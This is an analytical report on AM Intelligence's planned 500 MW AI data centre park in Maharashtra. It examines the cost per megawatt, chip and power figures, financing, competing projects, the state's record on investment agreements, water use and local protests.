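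Another project in the same part of Andhra Pradesh costs about the same per megawatt. In November the state approved a 720 MW data centre in Anakapalli, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). The developer, Balewadi Techpark, plans to invest ₹47,000 crore, according to Kumar's *Massive Data Centre Coming Up in AP with ₹47,000 Cr Investment* (2026). Google's planned 1 GW hub in Visakhapatnam costs about twice as much per megawatt, based on figures in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), so the cost of Google's hub may include some computers.

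| Project | Capacity | Investment | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM, Visakhapatnam | 512 MW | ₹31,387 crore | ₹61 crore |
| Balewadi Techpark, Anakapalli | 720 MW | ₹47,000 crore | ₹65 crore |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | 1,000 MW | ₹1.25 lakh crore | ₹125 crore |
| AM, Maharashtra | 500 MW | ₹1.14 lakh crore | ₹228 crore |
| AM, first 100 MW of Rubin GPUs | 100 MW | about ₹57,000 crore | ₹570 crore |

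The ₹1.14 lakh crore in the Maharashtra agreement would cover the buildings but only some of the chips needed to fill them. At the Visakhapatnam rate, the buildings for a 500 MW site would cost about ₹30,700 crore, leaving about ₹83,300 crore for computers. That would buy about a third of the machines at the cost of the first 100 MW, or about half at the August price.

The Andhra Pradesh approval is also the best evidence against the 8,000 jobs promised in Maharashtra. Andhra Pradesh expects up to 1,000 jobs from the same group's project at Visakhapatnam, which has slightly more capacity than the Maharashtra park. Adding chips to a building creates some work for technicians, but it would not require eight times as many staff.

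The Visakhapatnam approval lists exemptions from stamp duty and electricity duty, and help with power infrastructure and water. Business Standard's account does not mention a capital subsidy like Maharashtra's. If chips do count as eligible investment in Maharashtra, the group has a reason to put its most expensive equipment there and use Visakhapatnam for customers who bring their own.

### Why the May figures are so low

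The simplest explanation for the park's 2 kilowatts per chip is that the company based it on an earlier generation of chips. An eight-chip server from Nvidia's first Blackwell generation draws up to about 14 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, and the power needed for efficient cooling brings that close to 2. AM Group used the same figure for its Uttar Pradesh plan in January, seven months before it announced an order for the newer Rubin chips.

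But old chips would be a strange choice for a park that opens between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's newer racks use more power. The explanation also covers only part of the cost, since Yotta's Blackwell Ultra cluster costs twice as much per chip as the Maharashtra plan. For some work, the company could use smaller, cheaper processors, such as chips designed only to run finished models, but so far it has announced firm orders only for Nvidia GPUs.

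A Rubin GPU is a package that contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies. Nvidia has counted GPUs both by die and by package. In 2025 it called the Rubin rack NVL144, for its 144 dies, but it later went back to counting the 72 packages. If the 250,000 "chipsets" in Maharashtra are dies, the park would hold 125,000 packages, at 4 kilowatts and $96,000 each. The power would be about right, with a little to spare, and the cost would match Yotta's February figure.

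This explanation fits the figures, but no direct evidence supports it. AM Intelligence counts packages in its own orders, since 9,000 GPUs fill 125 racks of 72 packages each. Even with this correction, the cost per GPU would be less than half of what the company now expects to spend per GPU on its first 100 MW.

Some of the park's chips might belong to customers, such as a cloud company that rents space and power and installs its own machines. The company's plans seem to allow for this. It wants to offer 1 GW of "Compute-as-a-Service", in which it rents out computing, within a wider programme of 5 GW of "powered AI data centres". The Maharashtra agreement likewise has two parts, a data centre park and an AI compute hub.

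If AM Intelligence equipped the hub at $60 million per megawatt and built the rest at the Visakhapatnam rate, $12 billion would pay for about 160 MW of hub and 340 MW of space for tenants. At $40 million per megawatt, the hub could be about 260 MW. Either park would be sensible, and the tenants' spending could count towards the state's investment threshold. But 250,000 Rubins would still not fit in 500 MW, because the chips use the same amount of electricity whoever owns them.

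A finance company could also own the chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and its partners plan to set up special companies that would borrow against computing equipment, possibly tens of billions of dollars at a time, and lease it to Nvidia's clients. AM Intelligence could then fill its data centre without paying for every chip up front, but the rent would add to its running costs.

Taipei Times reported that some of Nvidia's largest customers expect to pay over 15 per cent more in many cases for servers shipped from early 2027, because memory has become so expensive. A 15 per cent increase would raise the cost of the Maharashtra plan from $24 million to less than $28 million per megawatt. A 50 per cent increase would raise it to $36 million, still below the cheapest of the company's later plans.

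The later budgets may include things that the Maharashtra figure leaves out. Part of the next 300 MW could be in the United States or Europe, where construction costs more than in India, and some of the money could go on power plants or batteries. The megawatt figures may also cover different equipment. If the 500 MW in Maharashtra were for computers only, and cooling added 30 per cent, the plan would allow 2.6 kilowatts per chip for the whole site, which would close less than half of the gap with the Hyderabad order.

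The company probably carried over a chip count from before it chose Rubin, and it may also expect tenants or finance companies to buy many of the machines. The count of 250,000 is the less reliable of the two May figures, because the park will hold far fewer chips if the company uses Rubins or anything more powerful, whoever pays for them.

The company could also stay within $12 billion by building less, but it would risk losing the state's special subsidies. These require at least 500 MW, and at the October price the company could afford only about 200 MW. Letting customers supply their own chips would keep the park at full size and protect the subsidies.

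### Getting the chips

Nvidia's most powerful systems are scarce, and orders from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon have produced backlogs of several years, according to Taipei Times. AM Intelligence has a shorter wait, with its August order due within about seven months and its October orders within nine. It may have reserved its place in the queue well before it announced the orders.

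The first phase in Maharashtra would need about 58,000 Rubins, twice as many as the company has ordered for all its sites. The second would need about 87,000 more. If delivery took nine months, the company could wait until 2027 to order for the first phase, but if it took two years, the company would already be late for a 2028 opening. Smaller buyers also have less bargaining power than the big cloud companies when supplies are short.

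The company could pay more even for chips it has already ordered. The Hyderabad racks are due just as the price increase of more than 15 per cent takes effect, and the company has not disclosed whether its contract fixes the price. If servers account for $5 billion of the first $6 billion, a 15 per cent increase would add $750 million.

US export rules are a further risk because they apply to Nvidia's chips wherever they go. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India and Malaysia. The basic limit for each country was roughly 50,000 H100 chips, an older Nvidia model, over three years, although approved companies could receive more. The rule measured computing performance, so the limit would have been far lower for Rubins. A park with 250,000 chips would have needed special approval.

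The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before companies had to comply. Older controls remained, but they were aimed mainly at China and countries from which chips might reach it, and did not generally require a licence for sales to an Indian company in India. Large shipments have continued. Yotta was already running more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in February 2026, and it presented its new cluster as a sign of closer technology ties between India and the United States.

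The company's announcements of its 2026 orders do not mention an export licence. But the chips for Maharashtra would arrive from 2028 to 2030, and a future US government could bring back limits by country or demand more control over who uses the machines. The second phase is more exposed to such changes than the first. Approval might be easier if the computing power served a US company.

### Raising the money

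Kolli told Bloomberg that the group would pay for its expansion with debt and equity. He argued that spending on chips soon turns into cash flow, and that the group could rely partly on its own balance sheet and its experience in the bond market, according to 张's *印度AI公司订购9000台英伟达Vera Rubin，成为亚洲首批买家之一*.

By late October the company was still looking for money for chips it had already ordered. It wanted to raise up to $3 billion in bonds, bank loans and other debt, and it expected another $300 million in advance payments from potential customers, according to Business Standard's *AI firm AM Intelligence seeks $3 billion financing for Nvidia chips order* (2026). The talks were at an early stage, and the Hyderabad chips were due to start arriving as little as two months later.

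The $3 billion probably covers all three orders, although Bloomberg's sources did not specify. Divided among all 29,000 GPUs, it comes to $103,000 each, close to what Yotta pays. If it covered only the Hyderabad order, it would come to $333,000 per GPU, far more than any of the other figures.

On that reading, the loan and the advances would cover $3.3 billion of the $6 billion cost of the first 100 MW. The other $2.7 billion would have to come from shareholders, more borrowing or later payments from customers. Chalamalasetty and Kolli will probably struggle to provide it themselves, because they owe more than $1.1 billion for their Greenko stake, with payments starting in mid-2027, soon after the last chips are due.

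Customers' advances are useful but small compared with the debt. At 10 per cent interest, $3 billion of debt would cost $300 million a year, so the advances would cover the first year's interest and none of the principal. At 14 per cent, the rate the founders pay on their own loan, the advances would cover less than nine months' interest. A long contract with a reliable customer would do more to reassure lenders. Kolli said only that a US customer had bought the first capacity, and the length and value of that deal are not public.

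Lenders have been generous to similar companies. Five banks agreed to lend Zankore, then one month old, up to $3.1 billion to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia and other parts of Southeast Asia, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*. Zankore had not yet built its first 100 MW. But Nvidia is a Zankore shareholder, which probably helped, and there is no public sign that Nvidia has invested in AM Intelligence.

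AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed more than $650 billion in under two years, according to Bloomberg. If lenders become more cautious, new companies with no record of running large data centres will probably be the first to have trouble borrowing. AI chips are also awkward collateral because they lose value quickly. Fortune reported that under Nvidia's plans, the financing could move to different buyers of the computing power, which would reduce the risk to lenders. That works while computing power is scarce, but it would be much harder in a glut, when several customers might fail at once.

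If 500 MW at the Maharashtra park cost $20 billion to $33 billion and the company borrowed half, it would need $10 billion to $17 billion of debt and the same amount from shareholders and customers. Even at the announced $12 billion, the loans would be twice what the company is trying to raise now. Lenders will want to see the Hyderabad site running and earning money before they commit to loans of that size, and it probably won't have a full year of results until 2028.

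### A quarter of a million chips in India

India has no official count of all its AI chips. The Press Information Bureau confirmed that the 38,000 GPUs the information technology minister cited in February 2026 are those on the government's shared computing service. The service also has 1,050 of Google's AI processors, and the government is building a separate secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs. Start-ups and researchers can rent the shared chips at a subsidised rate of less than ₹100 an hour, compared with more than ₹200 on the world market.

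The total is higher with private companies included. The shared service would have 58,000 GPUs with the 20,000 that the minister promised to add, and Yotta expected to have nearly 39,000 running by the autumn. The sum, about 97,000, counts some chips twice because Yotta committed more than 10,000 of its GPUs to the government's programme. It also leaves out other private owners and the foreign cloud companies, which have been investing heavily in India.

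The announced 250,000 chips would be more than two and a half times that combined figure. Running that many Rubin chips would take about 860 MW, or nine-tenths of India's total data centre capacity of 960 MW at the start of 2026. A more realistic 145,000 would still be about one and a half times the combined figure, and each chip would be much faster than most of those in use today.

The park might stand out less by 2030. Yotta's latest plan would add 95,000 GPUs, and Yotta has talked of having more than a million within three to five years. AM Intelligence's 29,000 GPUs will be a useful addition by mid-2027, though some are going to Malaysia and an American company has bought the first of them.

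## Maharashtra's data centre plans since the signing

Almost seven months after the signing, AM Intelligence's park still has no publicly reported site. Four news and web searches, three in English and one in Marathi, found no later report of a land allotment, state approval or construction. The searches did not cover the registers of grid applications and environmental clearances, so the company may have filed an application that went unreported.

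The lack of news is only weak evidence that the project has stalled, because companies often keep quiet while they negotiate for land. But the group has been more open in other states. It had a letter of intent for land in Uttar Pradesh about four weeks after signing there, and the Andhra Pradesh order that Business Standard reported in August names the village where the group will build.

The company cannot make much progress on permits until it has a site. Amazon's application for environmental clearance for a 473 MW data centre near Taloja, in Navi Mumbai, describes a 49-acre plot in two villages and six buildings, four of them seven storeys high. At that density, 500 MW would fit on about 52 acres. The data centre company Digital Edge reportedly plans 270 MW on 30 acres at Palava, or about 56 acres for 500 MW. Both figures are far below the 410 acres the park would need if it used land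 at the same rate as the group's Uttar Pradesh project.

The difference matters because land near Mumbai is expensive. Digital Edge paid around ₹1,000 crore for its plot, or ₹33 crore an acre. At that price, 56 acres would cost less than 2 per cent of the ₹1.14 lakh crore budget, but 410 acres would cost about 12 per cent. AM Intelligence Labs will probably have to build upwards or look further from the city.

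### Other projects in the state

Several other developers have announced large data centres in Maharashtra since May, and most have disclosed more about where they will build.

| Project | Announced | Capacity | Investment | Per megawatt | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM Intelligence, Mumbai region | May 2026 | 500 MW | ₹1.14 lakh crore | ₹228 crore | MoU |
| Cortex, Mumbai region and Pune | October 2026 | 510 MW | ₹60,000 crore | ₹118 crore | MoU, some land secured |
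| ReNew, Mumbai region | October 2026 | 750 MW | ₹70,000 crore | ₹93 crore | MoU, localities named |
| JW Global | June 2026 | 1,400 MW | ₹113,907 crore | ₹81 crore | MoU |
| AirTrunk, Raigad | June 2026 | 3,000 MW | ₹2 lakh crore | ₹67 crore | letter of intent for land |
| Lodha, Palava | September 2025 | 2,000 MW | over ₹30,000 crore | ₹15 crore | plots sold, one operator building |
| CoreWeave and AdaniConneX, Taloja | October 2026 | 240 MW | not published | – | site in hand, first phase due mid-2028 |

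AM Intelligence plans to spend nearly twice as much per megawatt as Cortex and more than three times as much as AirTrunk. AirTrunk's figure is most likely lower because its customers would bring their own machines. AirTrunk also plans two campuses in Andhra Pradesh, with a combined capacity of up to 1.8 GW, for ₹1.03 lakh crore, according to Business Today's *Blackstone backed AirTrunk plans ₹1.03 lakh crore investment in Andhra Pradesh* (2026). That is ₹57 crore per megawatt, close to what AM's Visakhapatnam site would cost without chips.

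The lowest figures in these announcements probably leave out much of the building work too. Amazon put the cost of its 473 MW near Taloja at about $430 million, or less than ₹9 crore per megawatt. Lodha's figure of ₹15 crore per megawatt is not much higher, although Geosquare's *Maharashtra Govt and Lodha Developers Team Up* (2025) reported that it covers spending by Lodha and the companies that move in. Those companies could easily spend several times as much.

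ReNew is the closest match to AM Intelligence. Both are renewable-energy companies entering the data centre business, and both want to open an integrated green park near Mumbai in 2028. ReNew promised only the minimum of 51 per cent green power, according to Business Standard's *ReNew signs MoU with Maharashtra for ₹70,000 crore green data centre park* (2026), while AM Intelligence promised 100 per cent. ReNew already has 1.75 GW of wind and solar plants running in Maharashtra. If they averaged 25 per cent of full output, they would produce about 440 MW, more than the 380 MW that ReNew's park would need to meet its green minimum at full load. ReNew has presumably sold most of that power already, so it would still need new plants, but it knows the state's grid and has built there before.

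ReNew's agreement also provides for help with two power feeds from independent sources, so that the park can keep running if one fails. The park would be spread across several sites, including Panvel, Khalapur, Taloja and Bhokharpada. If the state counts separate sites as one park, AM Intelligence could reach 500 MW without needing all its land in one plot.

Cortex, a new company of The Chatterjee Group, signed its agreement on 1 October. *Cortex Datacenters Plans Rs 60,000 Crore AI Campuses in Maharashtra* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has secured land in the Mumbai region and at Hinjewadi in Pune, and aims to open its first phase by September 2028. Cortex plans to start with 51 per cent green power and raise the share to 65 per cent. It expects about 4,000 direct and indirect jobs, half as many as AM Intelligence, although its planned capacity is slightly larger. Rediff's *TCG's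 Cortex DC To Develop 2 GW AI-Ready Data Centres In India* (2026) reported that the company wants to build 2 GW across India over seven years. It is unclear whether the ₹60,000 crore planned for Maharashtra includes any of that wider plan.

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, is a direct competitor to AM Intelligence's computing hub. *Liquid-Cooled AI Drives CoreWeave's 240MW India Push* (Hart, 2026) reports that CoreWeave will use three 80 MW buildings on the existing Taloja campus of AdaniConneX, a data centre developer. The partners are designing the buildings for Nvidia's Rubin chips. If they use as much power per chip as AM Intelligence's Hyderabad order, 240 MW could run about 72,000 chips. Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026, which should help it get chips and loans. An overseas customer that wants Rubin chips in Mumbai in 2028 may find CoreWeave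 the safer choice.

Fadnavis and AirTrunk's chief executive, Robin Khuda, exchanged a letter of intent, the step after an MoU, on 1 June, W.Media reported. It covers land at the Raigad Pen Growth Centre, a new business district across the harbour from Mumbai. AirTrunk belongs to the investment company Blackstone and entered India in April by taking over Blackstone's data centre business there. The state is clearly willing to offer large plots in the district, so AM Intelligence could build there too, though nobody has said it will.

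Lodha's park at Palava is the furthest along of the large parks, partly because Lodha already owned the land. Geosquare reported that the 370-acre site was to be one of the three parks under the original 2024 scheme. STT GDC had broken ground there by March 2026. In July Lodha confirmed a land sale to Digital Edge but did not confirm the planned data centre, according to w.media's *Palava land deal points to Digital Edge’s second India data center* (2026). Lodha told the stock exchange that buying and selling land was routine for a property company.

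Other projects have moved more slowly. The Tata Group agreed in January 2026 to an $11 billion technology and AI project with the Mumbai region's development authority, almost the same amount as the AM Intelligence plan, according to Governance Now's *MMRDA signs $26 bn MoUs in AI and sustainable industry at WEF* (2026). Bhagwat's *Maharashtra Govt, Tata Group Work On Time-Bound Roadmap* (2026) reported that the state and Tata were still preparing a timetable in September. They had, however, settled on 300 acres near the new Navi Mumbai airport. India's largest business group took eight months to get that far, so AM Intelligence's slow start is not unusual.

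AM Intelligence will also have to compete for land, grid connections and builders with even newer proposals. In October, Akshat Greentech proposed investing about ₹1 lakh crore in Navi Mumbai and Pune, partly in data centres, and the Sterlite Group proposed ₹84,500 crore of digital infrastructure and semiconductor projects at Shahapur and Khalapur, Business Standard reported. In November, Knight Frank counted 80 planned data centre projects in seven Indian cities. Mumbai had 34 of them, including 15 larger than 100 MW, according to Pudhari News' *Mumbai Data Centre Projects* (2026).

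### What $300 billion would build

Kaustubh Dhavse, the chief minister's investment adviser, said in September that Maharashtra had received more than $300 billion of "investment interest" in data centres and would have 5.7 GW of capacity by 2032, according to Business Standard's *Maharashtra sees over $300 bn investment interest in data centres* (2026). The state aims to reach 30 to 40 GW by 2047.

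The $300 billion is about ₹28.5 lakh crore. How much capacity it would buy depends mainly on whether it has to cover the cost of chips.

| Cost per megawatt | Taken from | ₹1.14 lakh crore would buy | $300 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₹67 crore | AirTrunk, Raigad | 1,710 MW | 43 GW |
| ₹93 crore | ReNew | 1,220 MW | 31 GW |
| ₹118 crore | Cortex | 970 MW | 24 GW |
| ₹228 crore | AM Intelligence, Maharashtra | 500 MW | 12.5 GW |
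| ₹570 crore | AM Intelligence's first 100 MW of Rubin chips | 200 MW | 5 GW |

At AirTrunk's or ReNew's cost per gigawatt, existing investor interest in the state would be enough to reach its 2047 target. But officials expect only 5.7 GW by 2032, including capacity already running. Mumbai had 768 MW in operation at the end of 2025, so the forecast implies at most 4.9 GW of new capacity. Building that much at the costs per gigawatt of AirTrunk, ReNew and Cortex would use between 11 and 20 per cent of the $300 billion.

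At the cost per megawatt of AM Intelligence's Rubin sites, $300 billion would pay for almost exactly the new capacity in the forecast. Most of the large proposals cost far less per megawatt, so the same sum would probably pay for more capacity than forecast. Officials probably expect companies to drop many of the plans or build them after 2032. "Interest" is also a looser word than "agreement", and Dhavse did not explain what the figure includes.

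The seven projects in the first table total 8.4 GW. If the forecast is right, less than 60 per cent of that capacity could be running by 2032, even if no other data centres were built. AM Intelligence's 500 MW would take up about a tenth of the capacity the forecast leaves room for.

Even 5.7 GW looks ambitious. To reach the forecast, Maharashtra would have to add about 700 MW a year, three times the 226 MW that Mumbai added in 2025. It would then need to add between 1.6 and 2.3 GW a year from 2032 to 2047.

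National figures also suggest slower growth. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) puts India's capacity at about 1.9 GW in the year to March 2026 and expects about 4.5 GW more over the next five years. If Maharashtra kept the 66 per cent share that Dhavse says it has now, it would have 4.2 GW in 2031. But the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield gives Mumbai about half of the country's current capacity and 43 per cent of planned projects. If Mumbai got 43 per cent of the 4.5 GW, it would have about 2.7 GW by 2031, and the rest of the state would have to supply 3 GW to meet the forecast for 2032.

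These comparisons are rough, because counts of India's capacity range from under 1 GW to KPMG's 1.9 GW. Some counts probably include only the power used by computers, or only data centres that rent out space. KPMG may also have finished its projection before the largest AI plans appeared. Still, Maharashtra's capacity would need to grow faster than the country's planned projects suggest, and KPMG reports that developers are increasingly choosing smaller cities.

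### How many agreements become projects

Maharashtra's government has published several very different success rates for its agreements.

| Speaker and date | All Maharashtra agreements | Davos 2025 agreements | Rate elsewhere or nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fadnavis, undated speech | 80–91% over ten years | – | 35–45% |
| Samant, July 2025 | – | 90% | – |
| Fadnavis, January 2026 | 50–55% | 75–80% | 25–30% |
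| Fadnavis, November 2026 | about 55% | over 75% | 35% |

Lokmat Times quoted the highest rate from a speech in the state legislature, and ETV Bharat reported the January figures. A ten-year success rate cannot be both 80 per cent and 55 per cent, so Fadnavis must have changed either the period or what he counts as a success.

The industries minister, Uday Samant, seems to have reached his figure of 90 per cent by counting projects as under implementation even when the company had rejected the land it was shown. In July 2025 he told the state assembly that, of 46 agreements signed at Davos that January, the state had given land to 15 companies, about a third, and was in the process of giving it to seven more, according to Lokmat Times' *Implementation of 90 pc MoUs signed during Davos summit underway*. Another 20 companies had turned down the land they were shown, and the state was looking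 for alternatives. Together these make 42 of 46, or 91 per cent.

By January 2026 the industries department was processing 34 of the 62 agreements from the same meeting, an official said in Geosquare's *Maharashtra Signs ₹14.5L Cr MoUs at Davos*. This meant the state had started allotting land or taken other early steps. The 34 agreements made up 55 per cent of the total by number and 59 per cent by value (₹9.22 lakh crore of ₹15.70 lakh crore). Large projects were therefore at least as likely as small ones to reach this stage, which is mildly encouraging for a plan as big as AM Intelligence's.

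In the same month, Fadnavis said that 75 per cent of the investment pledged at Davos in 2025 had "fructified on ground", according to News On AIR's *Maharashtra CM Devendra Fadnavis says MoUs worth ₹30 lakh crore signed* (2026). That cannot mean that companies had spent three-quarters of the money, because the department's official said that an agreement takes at least seven or eight years to be fully realised. Samant has said that the state has issued letters of intent worth ₹8 lakh crore, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Leads Nation In Implementing Davos Investment MoUs Worth ₹15.74 Lakh Crore*. This is about half of the Davos total, though it may include other agreements.

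In January 2026 Atul Londhe Patil, a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party, said the investment promises of the previous three years totalled nearly ₹50 lakh crore but had produced neither output nor jobs, according to Indian National Congress' *Fadnavis’ claims on investments* (2026). He also said that 70 to 80 per cent of the companies that signed agreements were not registered, but he did not name them. This share is hard to believe for the 2026 meeting as a whole, where the signatories included Volkswagen, Coca-Cola and Reliance, according to NewsBharati's *Then vs Now* (2026), an article that strongly supports the government.

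Londhe Patil's test is also too strict for recent agreements. By NewsBharati's yearly totals, about nine-tenths of the money promised at Davos since 2023 was promised at the 2025 and 2026 meetings. A factory agreed at those meetings might not be open yet, even if the project is succeeding.

Older agreements would be a fairer test. Those from Fadnavis's first term, which ended in 2019, are now at least seven years old, so most of the successful ones should be operating. Congress has asked for a public account of these agreements and those from the later government of Eknath Shinde, according to The Week's *Did Maharashtra secure record investment at Davos?* (2025). Prithviraj Chavan, a former Congress chief minister, likewise asked how many industries had started, how much companies had invested and how many real jobs they had created, as reported in Outlook Business' *MoUs Signed at Davos*.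 These are the right things to measure, and the percentage of agreements "under implementation" does not show them.

Congress has also criticised the state for going to Switzerland to sign agreements with companies from Mumbai. The party's Mumbai president, Varsha Gaikwad, pointed to a ₹1 lakh crore agreement with Lodha, whose owners are relatives of a state minister, according to Geosquare's *Congress Challenges Maharashtra’s Davos Investment Claims* (2026). Samant replied that nearly 80 per cent of Lodha's investment would be foreign. A local company can build a data centre as well as a foreign one, so this objection matters more to the cost of the trip than to the success rate. But Lodha had signed a ₹30,000 crore agreement for a park at Palava four months earlier. If the Davos figure includes that park, anyone who adds up the state's announcements will count it twice.

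Fadnavis put the total for Davos 2026 at ₹30 lakh crore, while Samant put it at ₹37 lakh crore. Samant may have included some of another ₹7–10 lakh crore of projects that Fadnavis said were at a preliminary stage.

On 5 December 2026, Ravindra Chavan, state president of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, said the government aimed to attract $100 billion of investment over five years, according to IANS's *Fadnavis-led govt delivers stellar performance on completion of two years* (2026). Companies had promised more than three times that amount in a single week at Davos. The target may cover only some kinds of investment. If it covers all kinds, the government expects well under a third of the Davos money to arrive by 2031, even if no other agreement brings in any.

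AM Intelligence signed at the state government's headquarters in Mumbai, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Govt Signs ₹1.14 Lakh Crore MoU For Green Data Centre*, so Fadnavis's general rate of about 55 per cent applies to it, not the higher one for Davos. The state could count the park as a success as soon as officials begin to allot land. Two-thirds of the Davos companies had no land after six months, so it is not unusual that the park has no reported site after nearly seven. But AM Intelligence promised 200 MW by 2028, and most of the Davos companies probably had more time.

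### Water and the June debate

The state's upper house, the Legislative Council, debated data centres on 25 June 2026, six weeks after the signing. In reply to Manisha Kayande's concerns, Samant promised an expert committee and said the government would ask Anil Kakodkar, a nuclear scientist, to lead it.

The committee is to study the effects on water, power, the environment, global warming and local livelihoods, IANS reported. It would include officials from the region's planning bodies, municipal corporations and the industries department. After it reports, the state would issue guidelines on environmental standards, tree planting, electronic waste and water. It is unclear whether Kakodkar accepted or whether the committee has started work. The membership Samant described leans towards officials from bodies that allot land and promote investment, and much would therefore depend on the outside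 experts.

Deshmukh reported that the treated wastewater Samant promised for cooling would come from municipal sewage, and that the data centres would get drinking water only for their staff. The minister said that projects around Khalapur and Taloja needed 200 million litres and those in the Trans Thane Creek industrial area another 100 million. IANS's account does not give a period, but a rough calculation shows that he must have meant litres a day.

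Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which many centres remove by evaporating water in cooling towers. Evaporating one litre carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. A park running at 500 MW produces 12 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so it would evaporate about 18 million litres a day. It would also have to flush out some water regularly to stop salts building up. At that rate of evaporation, 300 million litres a day would cool around 8 GW of data centres, close to the total of the large plans in the state. The same amount spread over a year would cool only about 23 MW.

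The 18 million litres a day for the AM Intelligence park is roughly the sewage of 180,000 people, at 100 litres each. The Mumbai region has far more sewage than that, but the company would need a treatment plant and a pipeline to its site. Samant said Amazon is spending about ₹500 crore on such works and Blackstone about ₹2,000 crore. If Blackstone's money is for AirTrunk's 3 GW in Raigad, the cost is about ₹67 lakh per megawatt. At that rate, the works for a 500 MW park would cost around ₹335 crore, or 0.3 per cent of AM Intelligence's budget. The company can easily afford that, but it may have to wait for the pipeline.

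Samant's assurance that drinking water and farms would remain "completely unaffected" is slightly overstated. Treated sewage can also supply factories, parks and some crops, so data centres would compete with those users. In a drought, cities pump less water to homes and so collect less sewage. The issue is sensitive now because in December Ravindra Chavan described the state's drought as unprecedented.

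A park can avoid most of this water use. Hart reported that CoreWeave's buildings at Taloja will cool the chips with liquid and use chilled water that does not evaporate. AM Intelligence also plans liquid cooling for its new sites, but the liquid only carries heat away from the chips in a closed loop. The company still has to choose whether to release that heat outside by evaporating water or by blowing air over radiators. Radiators save water but need more electricity and many fans, especially in Mumbai's hot months. The company has not announced its choice for Maharashtra.

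Other members of the house asked about using seawater, handling electronic waste and sharing the financial benefits with local councils. Seawater would suit a coastal site, although salt corrodes pipes and the warm water has to go back into the sea. Electronic waste could be a large problem at an AI park, because the owners may replace hundreds of thousands of chips about every five years.

Samant also promised that every data centre in Maharashtra would be strictly green, although his government had lowered the minimum green power requirement for subsidised parks 16 days earlier.

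### The protests in Thane

In July, hundreds of people from Balkum and Majiwada, two neighbourhoods of Thane, protested against a data centre that Amazon plans to build there on 53 acres. The citizens' group Wake Up Thanekar organised the demonstrations. The protesters object to the data centre being built among homes, schools and hospitals, and they fear for the local water and electricity supply, according to *Maharashtra Preparing FAQs On Data Centres, Educating People On Their Benefits* (Dodmani, 2026).

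Residents' main complaints also include noise and heat, Gajara reported. Cooling fans run day and night, and diesel generators start up for tests and power cuts. Walls block low-pitched hums less well than higher sounds because longer sound waves bend around them, so distance is often better protection. A 500 MW park would release as much heat as half a million small electric heaters. That would warm the air close to the site, but the effect on streets further away would depend on the wind, the height of the outlets and how much of the heat went into evaporating water.

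Fadnavis answered the protesters on 28 October. He said people "pick up the negative aspect very fast" and that the government needed to educate them about the benefits. It was preparing a list of frequently asked questions, along with policies on water, electricity and the effect of heat on neighbourhoods. He added that opposition in Maharashtra was smaller than in some other countries.

Better information may ease fears about drinking water if the pipelines for treated sewage get built, but it will do little for people who would live next to the fans. They mainly object to where the building would go, and the government can only address that by moving the site or requiring more space around it.

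AM Intelligence might avoid a similar dispute by choosing an industrial area or open land in Raigad, but farmers near Bhiwandi have resisted the state's land purchases for other industrial projects. The state's 2023 policy lets developers build data centres even in residential zones, so the planning rules alone would not have kept Amazon out of Balkum.

### The draft rules

The Maharashtra Pollution Control Board is working with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay to write rules for data centres. The board's chairman, Siddhesh Kadam, told Gajara in September that the state wanted new investment, but not if it harmed the environment. The board expected to finish the rules in a few months. At the end of October, Fadnavis still described the state's policies as being in preparation.

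The board plans to require buffer zones between data centres and homes and to encourage developers to build away from crowded areas. Data centres would have to cool their servers with recycled water instead of fresh municipal water, and they would probably need sound barriers around noisy equipment.

A buffer zone could be the most expensive of these for a park near Mumbai. The board has not announced a distance, but 100 metres can serve as an example. A square plot of 56 acres is about 475 metres across, so a 100-metre buffer on every side would double the land needed to about 112 acres. At the price Digital Edge paid, the extra land would cost nearly ₹1,900 crore. The company would avoid most of that cost on a site that already had a road, a creek or factories around it.

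The rules could also conflict, because a company that gives up evaporative cooling to save water needs more fans, which make more noise. Good rules would therefore set limits for water and noise together and let the developer choose the equipment. They would also have to cover generators, since a 500 MW site may need hundreds of them to keep running during a power cut.

It is unclear whether the rules would apply to projects that already have an MoU, but AM Intelligence would probably have to follow them anyway. A developer needs the pollution board's consent before building and again before operating, and the board can attach conditions each time. AM Intelligence has not announced a site, so it will most likely apply for consent after the rules are ready. Under ReNew's agreement, the state promises help only "in accordance with applicable policies and regulations", and AM Intelligence's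 agreement probably has a similar clause.

Amazon faces more difficulty at Balkum, where it has already chosen a site in a crowded neighbourhood. If the state exempts projects that are under way, Amazon could avoid the buffer rule, while AM Intelligence would have to follow it. Kakodkar's committee could later add conditions through its guidelines, but Samant gave no date for them.
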